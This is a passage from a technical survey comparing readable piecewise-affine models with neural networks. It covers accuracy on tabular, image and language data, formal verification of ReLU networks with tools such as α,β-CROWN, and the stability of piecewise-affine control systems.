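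Another variant replaces the network with 20 small blocks and limits how many inputs each can combine. This makes the interactions easier to inspect, but the variant was slightly less accurate than the plain network on three datasets and had an error of 0.107 on bike rentals.

### A linear layer on learned features

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, send the whole prediction through features that they try to label. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a set of features, only some of which are active at a time. Training takes four steps:

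1. Train an ordinary network on the table.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the outputs of the network's last hidden layer.
3. Retrain the network's final layer on the rebuilt values.
4. Multiply the autoencoder's output weights by the final layer's weights, so that each class score is a weighted sum of the features.

A separate program then labels each feature with a rule that describes the training rows where it is most active.

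The table gives macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally and is 1 for a perfect classifier:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Neural network | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Customer churn | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
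| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.632 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

XNNTab's score is within 0.01 of the ordinary network's on every dataset, so the linear layer barely reduces performance. XNNTab does better than the decision tree on all seven datasets but worse than XGBoost on six.

The model is easier to read on some datasets than on others. An average prediction uses about 3 active features on spam, 29 on income and 115 on forest cover. The rules describing these features are short, with 2.4 conditions on average, but they only approximate what the features compute. For example, one rule from the spam dataset describes emails with exclamation marks, dollar signs and a run of more than 42 capital letters, but it covers only 40% of the training emails that strongly activate its feature. Elhadri and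 colleagues acknowledge that some features that affect predictions get no rule at all.

The features can also overlap. On the income data, three have rules for unmarried people below a certain level of education, with age limits of 31, 34 and 37. Such features are often active together, so their separate weights can mislead a reader, as the coefficients of correlated inputs can.

### Whether networks need a readable replacement

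Some researchers would rather constrain a network during training to make it readable than explain it afterwards, because they argue that ordinary training doesn't make a network's parts meaningful. For example, a designer could force the values in each layer to be positive and add up to 1, so that a value close to 1 would mark a single active feature. Such constraints can slow training and shrink the gradients it relies on, and early experiments suggest that they are hard to apply. Lobet and Chiaromonte also distrust explanations made after training, which they think may make a black box look understandable without showing how it works.

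Barua and colleagues examine the trained network directly. They report that a few units often affect the output most, and that this specialization becomes stronger with more layers. In the eight-unit network trained on iris flowers, usually only one or two units stood out. A developer can use this to decide which units to examine, but not to learn what those units represent.

Constraints during training don't always reduce accuracy much. Those that Chu and colleagues used made the coefficients for coats and pullovers easier to read, and test accuracy was 86.7% with them and 86.8% without. XNNTab instead adds an autoencoder to a trained network to separate concepts that the network's units may mix. Elhadri and colleagues assume that each resulting feature has a single meaning in tabular data, but the low coverage of some of their rules gives some reason to doubt this.

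A prediction may be hard to read even if every unit is readable. Each unit in the three-unit network is a simple sum with a threshold, but to find out which of the four formulas applies, a reader has to combine the conditions of all three. With only 28 units, Barua and colleagues found almost 2,000 regions in the spam data. Someone who has to check a lending model before a bank uses it would still be better off with ten explicit regions, if they were accurate enough. But no short list of affine formulas can do what a language model does, so researchers have to study the network itself.

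## Accuracy: where explicit pieces fall behind

The accuracy lost by using a short list of affine formulas depends on the number of inputs and the kind of function that generated the data.

### The cost of more inputs

A straight line fits a smooth curve well over a short interval. If the curve's second derivative is never larger than 1, the best line over an interval of width h is wrong by at most h²/16, so halving the width cuts the error to a quarter. To get the error down to ε, the intervals must be about √ε wide. With d inputs between 0 and 1, the regions must be about that narrow in every direction, and filling the space takes on the order of

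(1/√ε)^d = ε^(−d/2)

of them. For ε = 0.01, this is about 100 regions with two inputs and 10^10 with ten, ignoring constants.

The number of training examples also has to grow. Suppose n noisy examples are spread evenly over the inputs, and a local linear fit uses the ones in a neighbourhood of width h. The curvature it misses adds about h⁴ to the squared error. The neighbourhood holds about nh^d examples, so noise adds about 1/(nh^d). A wider neighbourhood increases the first term and reduces the second. The best compromise is h = n^(−1/(4+d)), which gives a squared error of about

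n^(−4/(4+d)).

*The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) gives the same rate for kernel regression, which averages nearby targets instead of fitting a line to them. With 10,000 examples and ten inputs, the best width is about 0.52, so the "local" neighbourhood covers about half the range of every input.

| Inputs | Regions for an error of 0.01 | Extra data to cut the squared error tenfold |
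|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 times |
| 2 | 100 | 32 times |
| 5 | 100,000 | 178 times |
| 10 | 10^10 | 3,162 times |
| 20 | 10^20 | 1,000,000 times |

Real data are often easier than this table suggests. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the data lie on a smooth, lower-dimensional surface, the difficulty depends on that surface's dimension. A dataset with 20 columns that mostly rise and fall together may behave like one with three.

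### Networks on generic smooth functions

Neural networks face the same limits when all we know about a function is that it has bounded second derivatives. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) proves that about ε^(−d/2) weights, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to approximate any such function to within an error of ε. The proof places a grid over the inputs, takes an affine function at each grid point, and blends neighbouring ones with a soft gate. The network then approximates this blend, so it computes much the same function as an explicit model would.

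Yarotsky also proved lower bounds for a single network design that must approximate every function of this kind. If the depth grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, the design needs about ε^(−d/2) weights, again up to logarithmic factors. At any depth, it needs at least about ε^(−d/4), which is 100,000 for ten inputs and an error of 0.01. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov--Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) describes a later result by Yarotsky for much deeper networks, whose depth grows in proportion to their size. These networks achieve a better rate for continuous functions, but the number of inputs is still in the exponent.

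Learning from examples also has a limit that applies to every method. For functions of this smoothness, none can improve on the rate n^(−4/(4+d)) in the worst case. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) notes that, without further assumptions, deep networks are also subject to the curse of dimensionality, meaning that learning gets harder as the dimension d grows.

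Networks do gain when a function is smoother than this. With four bounded derivatives instead of two, Yarotsky's upper bound falls to about ε^(−d/4), while a list of affine pieces gains nothing in general, because each piece still misses the curvature. The network's advantage comes from folding. If t is again the function that folds the interval from 0 to 1 at its midpoint, then

x² ≈ x − t(x)/4 − t(t(x))/16 − t(t(t(x)))/64.

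At x = 0.3, the three folds give 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and the formula gives 0.09375 instead of 0.09. Each further fold cuts the largest error to a quarter. With nine folds, the error is below one millionth and the graph has 512 straight pieces. Since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), a network that can square numbers can also multiply them, so it can build polynomials with little computation.

### Functions built from simpler parts

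The largest gap appears when a function of many inputs is a combination of functions of few inputs. Take

f(x) = ½(x₁² + … + x₁₀²),

with every input between 0 and 1. Along any straight line, its second derivative is 1. An affine piece that stays within 0.01 of f on a convex region therefore can't extend more than 0.4 in any direction, because 0.4²/16 = 0.01. No shape of that diameter fills more than 0.000026% of the ten-dimensional cube, so an explicit model needs at least 3.8 million regions.

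But f is also a sum of ten curves. Eight straight pieces approximate each curve to within 0.001, so 80 pieces are enough for the whole sum. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 80 units can compute this approximation with 961 stored numbers, most of them zero. An explicit list of the same function's regions has 8^10 entries, or about a billion. Plots of the ten curves show the whole function, so a readable additive model would do as well as the network here, and the only problem is the size of the explicit list.

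Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved a general result of this kind. Suppose the true function is a chain of steps, where each component of a step takes at most t inputs and has smoothness β (roughly, β bounded derivatives, with β at least 1). A suitable network then has a squared error of about

n^(−2β/(2β+t)),

up to logarithmic factors. The total number of inputs no longer appears in the exponent. If 20 inputs combine two at a time and β is 2, cutting the error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data, compared with a million times for a generic function of 20 inputs.

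The theorem assumes that the network is sparse, meaning most of its weights are zero, and that training comes close to the lowest possible error on the examples. It does not show that gradient descent achieves this. Schmidt-Hieber also suggests that the constants may be large, which would explain why deep learning has tended to beat other methods only on large samples.

Schmidt-Hieber considered functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is an unknown curve. Networks learn these at a rate that doesn't depend on d. Wavelet estimators, which add up small waves at fixed positions and scales, learn them more slowly as d grows. If h is continuous with bounded slope and d is 20, their error falls no faster than n^(−1/11), so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 billion times as much data.

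This lower bound applies to wavelets, not to every piecewise-affine model. An oblique split or a PARC boundary can divide points exactly by the value of the sum x₁ + … + x_d. A model with such boundaries needs few regions if training finds that direction.

### The parity of 20 bits

Parity shows how much direction matters. The parity of 20 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If a linear model tree splits on single bits and two bits can still vary within a leaf, the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 need outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0, or the reverse. No affine function can produce these, because its outputs for 00 and 11 must have the same sum as its outputs for 01 and 10. Each leaf must therefore fix at least 19 bits, so it covers at most two of the 2^20 possible inputs, and the tree needs at least 2^19, or 524,288, leaves.

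Let s be the sum of the bits. As s goes from 0 to 20, the parity alternates between 0 and 1, and a zigzag with 20 straight pieces passes through all the values. Even a prototype model can represent this zigzag, using 20 prototypes evenly spaced along the line from all zeros to all ones. These divide the cube into one slab for each piece, and the model stores 820 numbers. A network that folds s/32 five times computes the same values with ten units and 69 numbers.

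Training is the hard part. If a greedy tree splits on one bit at a time, the first 18 splits on a path don't improve the fit, because exactly half the inputs in each group still have odd parity and the best affine fit is a constant ½. A split on s would help immediately. Separating sums up to 9 from larger ones leaves 61% odd inputs on one side and 43% on the other. But oblique splits can use any combination of weights, and no single bit indicates that equal weights are worth trying. A network also has to find this direction, so gradient descent may not reach the ten-unit solution even though it exists.

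Bengio and colleagues proved a similar result for kernel machines, which add up bell-shaped Gaussian bumps of equal width. If the bumps are centred on possible inputs, solving parity on d bits takes at least 2^(d−1) of them, or 524,288 for 20 bits. If the centres can be anywhere, d + 1 bumps are enough, or 21. As with the tree, the first number is large because of restrictions on where the parts can go.

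Examples near the query can even be misleading. Flipping one bit reverses the parity, so the 20 inputs closest to any query all have the opposite parity. Bengio and colleagues report that, for some training set sizes, a support vector machine trained on parity may predict roughly the opposite of the correct answers on unseen inputs.

Bengio, Delalleau and Simard examined trees in *Decision trees do not generalize to new variations* (2010). A tree fits each leaf's formula only to the examples in that leaf, so even a tree that has seen half the million inputs has no basis for predicting parity in a leaf without examples. Leaves that do contain examples may have very few. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) notes that, unlike a network's hidden units, a typical node low in a tree uses only a very small fraction of the training data.

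Bengio and colleagues argue more broadly that a function can vary a great deal and still have a short description. For example, a few lines of code can compute parity for any number of bits. A method that assumes only that nearby inputs have similar outputs can't use such a description, so it has to learn every variation separately.

### Tables

Most tabular datasets are less demanding than parity, and a single affine function is sometimes hard to beat. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built the *TabArena* benchmark to settle such comparisons. They kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined from earlier studies, each with 500 to 250,000 training rows. They excluded duplicates, data that don't come from a real prediction task, and data generated from a formula. The last rule would remove 18 of the 26 regression datasets on which Bemporad tested PARC. Only 9 of the 72 datasets in CC-18,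 one of the collections used to test TICL³, met all the criteria.

TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A gap of 400 points means that the higher-rated model should win on 91% of datasets. These ratings come from *Thinking in Depth* (2026), which compared 37 methods on all 51 datasets:

| Model | Kind | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | Foundation model | 1,883 |
| EXAONE-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,850 |
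| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1,729 |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1,651 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | Network trained on each table | 1,558 |
| TabM, tuned and ensembled | Network trained on each table | 1,501 |
| Linear, tuned and ensembled | One affine function | 1,033 |
| Linear, default settings | One affine function | 897 |

By these ratings, RealMLP should beat the best linear model on 95% of datasets, and TabFM should beat it on 99%. The top of the ranking is still changing quickly. In November 2026, *TabAbax* (2026) ranked Kumo-Tabular, which won 94.6% of its comparisons, first among 99 methods. The same month, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported that LimiX-2-1016 was 27 points ahead of Kumo-Tabular on a leaderboard of 109 entries.

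These ratings measure how often one model beats another, but not by how much. On TabArena's classification datasets, logistic regression was about seven percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, while TICL³ was only 0.3 points behind. But TabFM should now beat TabICLv2, the network that guides TICL³, on 79% of datasets.

The 16 models that Erickson and colleagues tested include no explicit model with several affine pieces, such as a linear model tree or a prototype model. The linear model has one piece, and the only other model designed for readability is EBM, which is additive. The benchmark therefore gives a lower and an upper reference point for explicit models but doesn't show where between them a good one would fall. PILOT's results against random forests suggest that a linear model tree could rank well above the linear model, but they don't show how far it would be from RealMLP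 or TabFM.

Part of the networks' lead comes from ensembling, which averages many trained versions of a model. Erickson and colleagues tried up to 201 settings for each model, trained eight versions for each setting, and combined the settings that worked best together. Neural networks ranked first with this last step, but CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, ranked first without it. Averaging linear regressions still gives one formula, but averaging explicit piecewise models produces a model with many more regions, as in a forest of PILOT trees.

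### Images

Images have many more inputs, and a single pixel means little on its own. In *SPINE*, Grover, Tapase and colleagues (2021) trained one of the few explicit piecewise-affine (PWA) models to be tested on standard image benchmarks. The model computes a maximum of minima of affine functions, a form that Ovchinnikov proved can represent any continuous PWA function.

This form is difficult to train directly. At any input, only one affine function determines the output, so gradient descent leaves all the others unchanged. Grover and colleagues therefore start with a smooth version,

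y = (1/a) ln Σᵢ [1 / Σⱼ exp(−a fᵢⱼ(x))],

where the inner sum acts as a soft minimum and the outer sum as a soft maximum. The number a controls the sharpness. For min(x, 1) at x = 1, the soft minimum is 0.31 when a is 1 and 0.93 when a is 10, while the exact value is 1. After training, they copy the affine functions into the exact form and train it a little more.

They gave each class its own score of this kind and tested the model on the raw pixels of MNIST's handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST's clothing and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. These are the accuracies:

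| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth version | 98% | 89% | 51% |
| Exact max-min form | 97% | 88% | 46% |
| Network with four hidden layers | 98% | 89% | 49% |

The explicit model was about as accurate as the network on all three, but the network was a weak baseline because it was fully connected, a design that doesn't build in the relationship between neighbouring pixels. Large pretrained image networks had passed 99% on CIFAR-10 by 2020, so 46% and 49% are both very low. The smooth version reached 51% only with a ≤ 0.1, which blends the affine functions heavily. A sharper version, with a = 10, scored 45% before conversion to the exact form and 46% afterwards.

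The explicit model isn't short, either. For MNIST, each of the ten classes has 16 groups of four affine functions. That makes 640 functions with 785 coefficients each, or about half a million numbers.

Grover and colleagues also trained the smooth version to copy one output of an MNIST network, using 1,024 affine functions each time. The mean squared error was 0.015 with 16 groups of 64 functions and 0.060 with 1,024 groups of one, an arrangement that gives only a soft maximum. A maximum of affine functions can only curve upwards, so a good copy needs minima as well.

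A convolutional network does better on photographs because it reuses the same weights at every position. Suppose a model has to detect a 5-by-5-pixel pattern anywhere in a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph. One convolutional unit stores 76 numbers and applies them at all 784 positions. An explicit maximum needs a separate affine function for each position, each with 3,073 coefficients, for a total of 2.4 million. If the score adds the best match for one pattern to the best match for another, the list can grow to one formula for each of the 784² pairs of positions, or more than 600,000. Images are built from small parts, and as with the sum of ten curves, a list has to include every combination of them.

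On 13 small tabular datasets, where the inputs are individually meaningful, the exact form did about as well as a ReLU network. It was better on four, worse on five and equal on four. Its largest lead in accuracy, 83% against 75%, was on a dataset of only 214 glass samples.

### Language

Besides the problem of size, language has interactions between words. "Not" reverses the judgement in "not good" and "not bad", so classifying "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" amounts to computing the parity of two bits, and no affine function of the individual words gets all four right. A model can add a region for phrases that contain "not", but longer texts have many such interactions, and they can occur anywhere.

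Even a single affine piece of a language model would be enormous. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, and predicts the next one from the previous 1,000. With a yes-or-no input for every vocabulary entry at every position, it has 100 million inputs. A single piece needs an affine formula for each of the 100,000 possible predictions, which takes ten trillion coefficients in total.

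Language models avoid this by converting each fragment into a list of learned features and applying the same weights at every position. A piecewise-affine component could take those features as input instead of the text. Grover and colleagues suggest replacing fully connected layers in language systems with their design, but they tested it only on artificial data, tables and images.

### Linear rules on learned features

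Defenders of readable models can therefore reply that a network should supply the features and a readable rule should make the decision. Grover and colleagues tried this by placing the smooth version of their model on top of a convolutional network and training both from scratch. Accuracy rose from 98% to 99.52% on MNIST, from 89% to 92% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 51% to 74% on CIFAR-10, where nearly half the errors disappeared. On tabular data, XNNTab's linear layer did about as well as the ordinary network.

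This approach recovers much of the accuracy, but it relies on the network to learn the features. Grover and colleagues found that ordinary fully connected layers did about as well on the same kind of features, so the improvement came from the convolutional network rather than the affine pieces. A reader can see that a feature added 2.3 to the score for "cat", but has to study the network to learn what the feature detects.

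How much this matters depends on the features. In the parity problem, the useful feature is the sum of the bits, which is easy to understand, and a zigzag function with 20 pieces computes the parity from that sum. A lender's model may likewise depend on the ratio of debt to income. A piecewise-affine model needs many regions to approximate this ratio from debt and income as separate inputs, but if the modeller adds the ratio as an input, one readable formula may be enough.

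Such hand-made features could help explicit models on tabular data, where people often know which combinations matter. TabArena doesn't measure this, because Erickson and colleagues added no features to the datasets. They acknowledge that adding them could improve accuracy and change the ranking.

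## What can be proved about an explicit model and about a network

Test accuracy measures how well a model does on typical inputs, but the designer of a controller may need to know that no input leads to an unsafe command. The simplest guarantee of this kind is that the output stays below a limit everywhere in a box, which is defined by a range for each input variable.

### Checking region by region

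Take the three-unit network that we turned into an explicit model by hand. Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, and set the limit at 3.5. A linear programme finds the largest output in each region:

| Region | Formula | Largest output | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ ½ | 4x₁ − 4x₂ − 1 | 3 | (1, 0) |
| x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and 3x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2 | 6x₁ − 2x₂ − 3 | 3 | (1, 0) |
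| Everywhere else | 1 | 1 | anywhere |

The output never exceeds 3, so the limit holds. If the limit were 2.5, the same programmes would return (1, 0) as an input that breaks it. Each region here includes its boundary. In a model with jumps, a boundary point belongs to only one region, so counting it in both can only make the check stricter.

A linear model tree that splits on single inputs can be checked without a solver. Each leaf is a box, and its affine function is largest at the corner where every input with a positive coefficient is at its maximum and every other input is at its minimum. For a tree with 300 leaves and 20 inputs, the check takes 6,000 multiplications.

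The max-min form that Grover and colleagues trained on images makes it easy to prove an upper limit on the output, but not a lower one. The output reaches a limit only when every affine function in some group reaches it, so an upper limit can be proved with one linear programme per group. Their digit classifier has 16 groups of four functions for each class, so it needs 16 programmes per class. To prove a lower limit, we have to rule out inputs where every group contains at least one function below the limit, and there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, ways to pick one function from each group.

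Such proofs aren't possible for query-specific rules. TICL³ fits a different formula for each query, so a bound on one formula doesn't cover the next query.

### Why the question is hard for a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network break such a limit is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method can quickly find one or rule one out for every network.

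Proving a bound on a network's output can be hard because a small network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", that must all hold. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, so A, B and C become a, b and c. This clause becomes the unit max(0, b − a − c), which, when the inputs are whole numbers, outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Each variable also adds a term such as a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network's output is minus the sum of all these terms. It is 0 at a solution and negative everywhere else, so proving that it stays below 0 means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

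Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that uses a similar encoding. It contains 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, each with up to 100 variables. Because the answers are known in advance, the benchmark is used to find errors in verification software.

An explicit model can't avoid this difficulty. The network for a puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs only 700 units, but its function has at least 2¹⁰⁰ regions because each variable adds a kink at ½. Solving one linear programme per region is fast only when there are few regions.

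### Encoding both models for a solver

A mixed-integer linear programme (MILP) can represent either kind of model. Bemporad gives each of PARC's K regions a variable δ_j that is either 0 or 1, and requires these variables to add up to 1. If s_j(x) is the gate's score for region j, then for every other region i,

s_i(x) ≤ s_j(x) + M(1 − δ_j).

When δ_j is 1, region j must have the highest score. When δ_j is 0, the large constant M makes the inequality hold for every input in the box. Similar inequalities make the output equal to the chosen region's formula.

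For a ReLU unit, suppose its weighted sum z always lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. One yes-or-no variable δ and four inequalities describe its output h:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1 these give h = z, and with δ = 0 they give h = 0. A unit that is always on or always off in the box needs no δ. The 30 variables of a PARC model with 30 regions have only 30 allowed combinations, since exactly one of them is 1, while those of 30 undecided ReLU units can have up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

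Bemporad measured how long a free solver, CBC, took to find the inputs that bring PARC's prediction as close as possible to 3. The model was one of those fitted to the sine function of two inputs:

| Regions | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (milliseconds) | 8 | 29 | 85 | 251 | 1,420 |

With ten times as many regions, solving took about 180 times as long. The number of comparisons between scores grew almost as much, from 6 to 870. One linear programme per region would also solve this problem. The MILP is more useful when the model is part of a larger problem that involves other choices, such as which of several machines to run.

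### How verifiers bound a network

The direct way to check a network is to try every unit both on and off. As Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, the number of linear programmes this takes can grow exponentially with the number of units. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built, delays splitting units into these two cases. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), it keeps a trial value for every variable, even if some values break a constraint, and tries to repair these violations one unit at a time. When it does split a unit, it creates one problem with the unit on and another with it off.

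Newer verifiers avoid most splits by calculating bounds on every unit. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, does this. The three-unit network illustrates the method. Its units are h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₃ = max(0, h₁ + 2h₂ − 1), and its output is 2h₃ + 1.

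The crudest approach computes a range for each unit separately. Over the box, h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1, so the sum inside h₃ is at most 2 and the output is at most 5. This bound is too loose to prove the limit of 3.5 because it allows for h₁ and h₂ both equalling 1 at the same input, but h₁ reaches 1 only at (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, 0).

α,β-CROWN instead keeps track of how each bound depends on the inputs. If z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the graph of max(0, z) lies on or below the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, this gives

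h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

The sum inside h₃ is therefore at most 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which never exceeds 1.5, so the output is at most 4. This bound is tighter but still above 3.5.

The next step is to consider separately the cases where h₁ is off and where it is on. If h₁ is off, the sum inside h₃ is 2h₂ − 1, which is at most x₁ − x₂ and so at most 1. If h₁ is on, the sum is at most 2x₁ − 1, which is also at most 1. The output is therefore at most 3 in both cases, which proves the limit. The proof needs only these two cases, although the three units have eight on/off patterns.

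For control problems, α,β-CROWN usually splits the input box instead of a unit. In a smaller box, more units stay on or off throughout, and the straight lines fit the others more tightly. One rule is to split the input that most affects the current bound. Here that input is x₁, and splitting its range at ½ lowers the bound to 1.33 on the left half and 3.67 on the right, so the right half needs more splitting.

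α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then calculates bounds once without splitting the box, and finally splits the box until it has proved the property on every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown". Calculating the bounds once takes about as long as one backward pass in training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of small boxes at once.

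### Sizes and properties within reach

The standard early test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Proofs originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each property. It also included tasks on much larger networks, such as an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but a task can be included even if no tool can solve it.

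Ladner and colleagues report a more informative test of α,β-CROWN on image classifiers. It had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 network-image pairs to determine whether a small change to the pixels could alter the predicted class. It timed out on 2,994 pairs, or 5%, but the rate was 14% for one network.

These networks had gone through "certified training", which makes proofs easier but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it stayed correct on 66.0% of images when every colour value changed by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding network was correct on 57.2% of images and provably correct on 35.5%. Even without these changes, both networks were far less accurate than large pretrained networks, which reach 99%, so provable networks, like readable ones, can lose a lot of accuracy.

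In another benchmark from the competition, a list of linear models, each covering one region of inputs, approximates a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Verifiers have to prove that, throughout each region, the network's output stays within a given margin of that region's linear model. If they succeed, the list explains the network with an error no larger than the margin, and any limit proved for the list also holds for the network once we add the margin.

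A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one benchmark contains hidden counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while a real computer rounds every result, so an output very close to a limit can be on one side of it in the proof and on the other when the network runs.

### Networks with learned curves

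Some networks learn a separate curve for each unit instead of using ReLU everywhere. In Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), these curves can have many bends, so the usual bounds can be very loose. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, replace each curve with straight pieces and an allowance for the error. Their method has four steps:

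1. For each unit and each possible number of pieces, find the breakpoints that give the smallest error.
2. Estimate how much an error in each unit could change the network's output.
3. Divide a fixed total number of pieces among the units so that the estimated output error is as small as possible.
4. Write each set of pieces as a sum of ReLU units, and use a MILP to find the range of the output.

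The 13 test networks had between 20 and 22,200 parameters. On ten of them, this method, with an average of five pieces per unit, gave a narrower output range than using five pieces for every unit. For a weather model, the width of the range fell from 0.877 to 0.691 when each input could vary by 0.1 in either direction. A further network, with 53,200 parameters, exceeded the 1,000-second limit with all but the smallest numbers of pieces.

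The ranges are probably still much wider than the true ones. When the inputs to the weather model could vary by only 0.01, a tenth as much as before, the width was still 0.511. Most of that width must come from the allowance for errors in the straight pieces, not from real changes in the output. Schwartz and colleagues measured each curve's error at 1,000 points and left out the correction for error between those points. They found this correction negligible in the cases they checked, but without it the ranges aren't strict proofs.

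### Many steps in a row

A controller acts repeatedly, and each command affects the next state it receives. If the controller and the machine together form a PWA system with K regions, each step applies one of K affine formulas, so there are up to K^T possible sequences of regions over T steps. With 5 regions and 10 steps, that is about 9.8 million sequences.

A single linear programme can check each sequence, because composing affine formulas gives another affine formula. Many sequences are impossible, and a MILP with KT binary variables can rule out large groups of them at once. Even so, a list of sequences that is short enough to check for one step can become far too long for a hundred steps.

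For a network, Li and colleagues avoid the sequences by calculating a box that contains every possible next state and using it as the starting box for the following step. This is fast, but the boxes can grow even when the true set of states doesn't. Suppose a system with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box that contains a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. After ten steps the calculated box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set is still a square of the same size. With an explicit model, one can follow the exact set, which here takes only one affine formula per step.

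### Stability

Engineers often want a guarantee that holds for all time, for example that a controller will always bring the machine back to its target. A system is stable if every starting state leads to the target and small disturbances stay small.

Checking each formula separately doesn't establish this. Consider a system with two regions and the target (0, 0):

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the next state is (0, 2x₁).
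- If x₁ < x₂, the next state is (2x₂, 0).

Either formula alone brings every state to the target in two steps. Together they take (1, 0) to (0, 2), then to (4, 0), then to (0, 8), and the state continues to double at each step.

Blondel and Tsitsiklis studied systems of this kind, which follow a different linear formula on each side of a flat boundary, in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems* (1997). They proved that basic questions about the stability and control of simple nonlinear systems are either NP-hard or undecidable. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

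*Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 2000) proves that stability is undecidable for PWA systems with jumps and at least two state variables. The proof builds a simple computer with two counters out of affine formulas. A number between 1 − 1/2^w and 1 − 1/2^(w+1) represents a counter value of w. Adding 1 to the counter halves the number's distance from 1, and subtracting 1 doubles it. For example, 0.6 represents a count of 1, and halving its distance from 1 gives 0.8, which represents 2. The counter is at zero when the number is below ½, so a region boundary at ½ can test for zero. The system reaches its target from every starting state only if the computer halts from every starting configuration, and the paper proves that no algorithm can decide whether it does.

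Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999) proved that stability is undecidable even for continuous PWA systems with three state variables, and for systems that compute weighted sums and clip each result to between −1 and 1. Two ReLU units can do this clipping, so there is also no general test for the stability of a ReLU network with one hidden layer that receives its own output as its next input.

A system f with one state variable, no jumps and a target of 0 is stable if and only if f(x) and f(f(x)) are both below x for every positive x, and both above x for every negative x. For example, the system with f(x) = −x/2 for x ≥ 0 and f(x) = −1.5x for x < 0 is stable because two steps multiply any state by 0.75, although the formula −1.5x would diverge on its own.

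For larger systems, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and lower after every step. The simplest choice is a single quadratic function, such as x² when there is one state variable. This choice fails in the example because a step from −1 to 1.5 raises x² from 1 to 2.25.

A piecewise-quadratic Lyapunov function uses a different quadratic in each region. In the example, let V(x) be x² for positive x and px² for negative x. A step from the positive side to the negative side lowers V if p < 4, and a step back lowers it if p > 2.25. Any p between 2.25 and 4 therefore proves stability. With p = 3, V falls from 3 to 2.25 to 1.69 as the state moves from −1 to 1.5 to −0.75.

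With several state variables, V(x) = xᵀP_j x in region j, where P_j is a symmetric matrix. If the formula in region j is A_j x, it is enough that every P_j is positive definite and that

A_jᵀ P_i A_j − P_j

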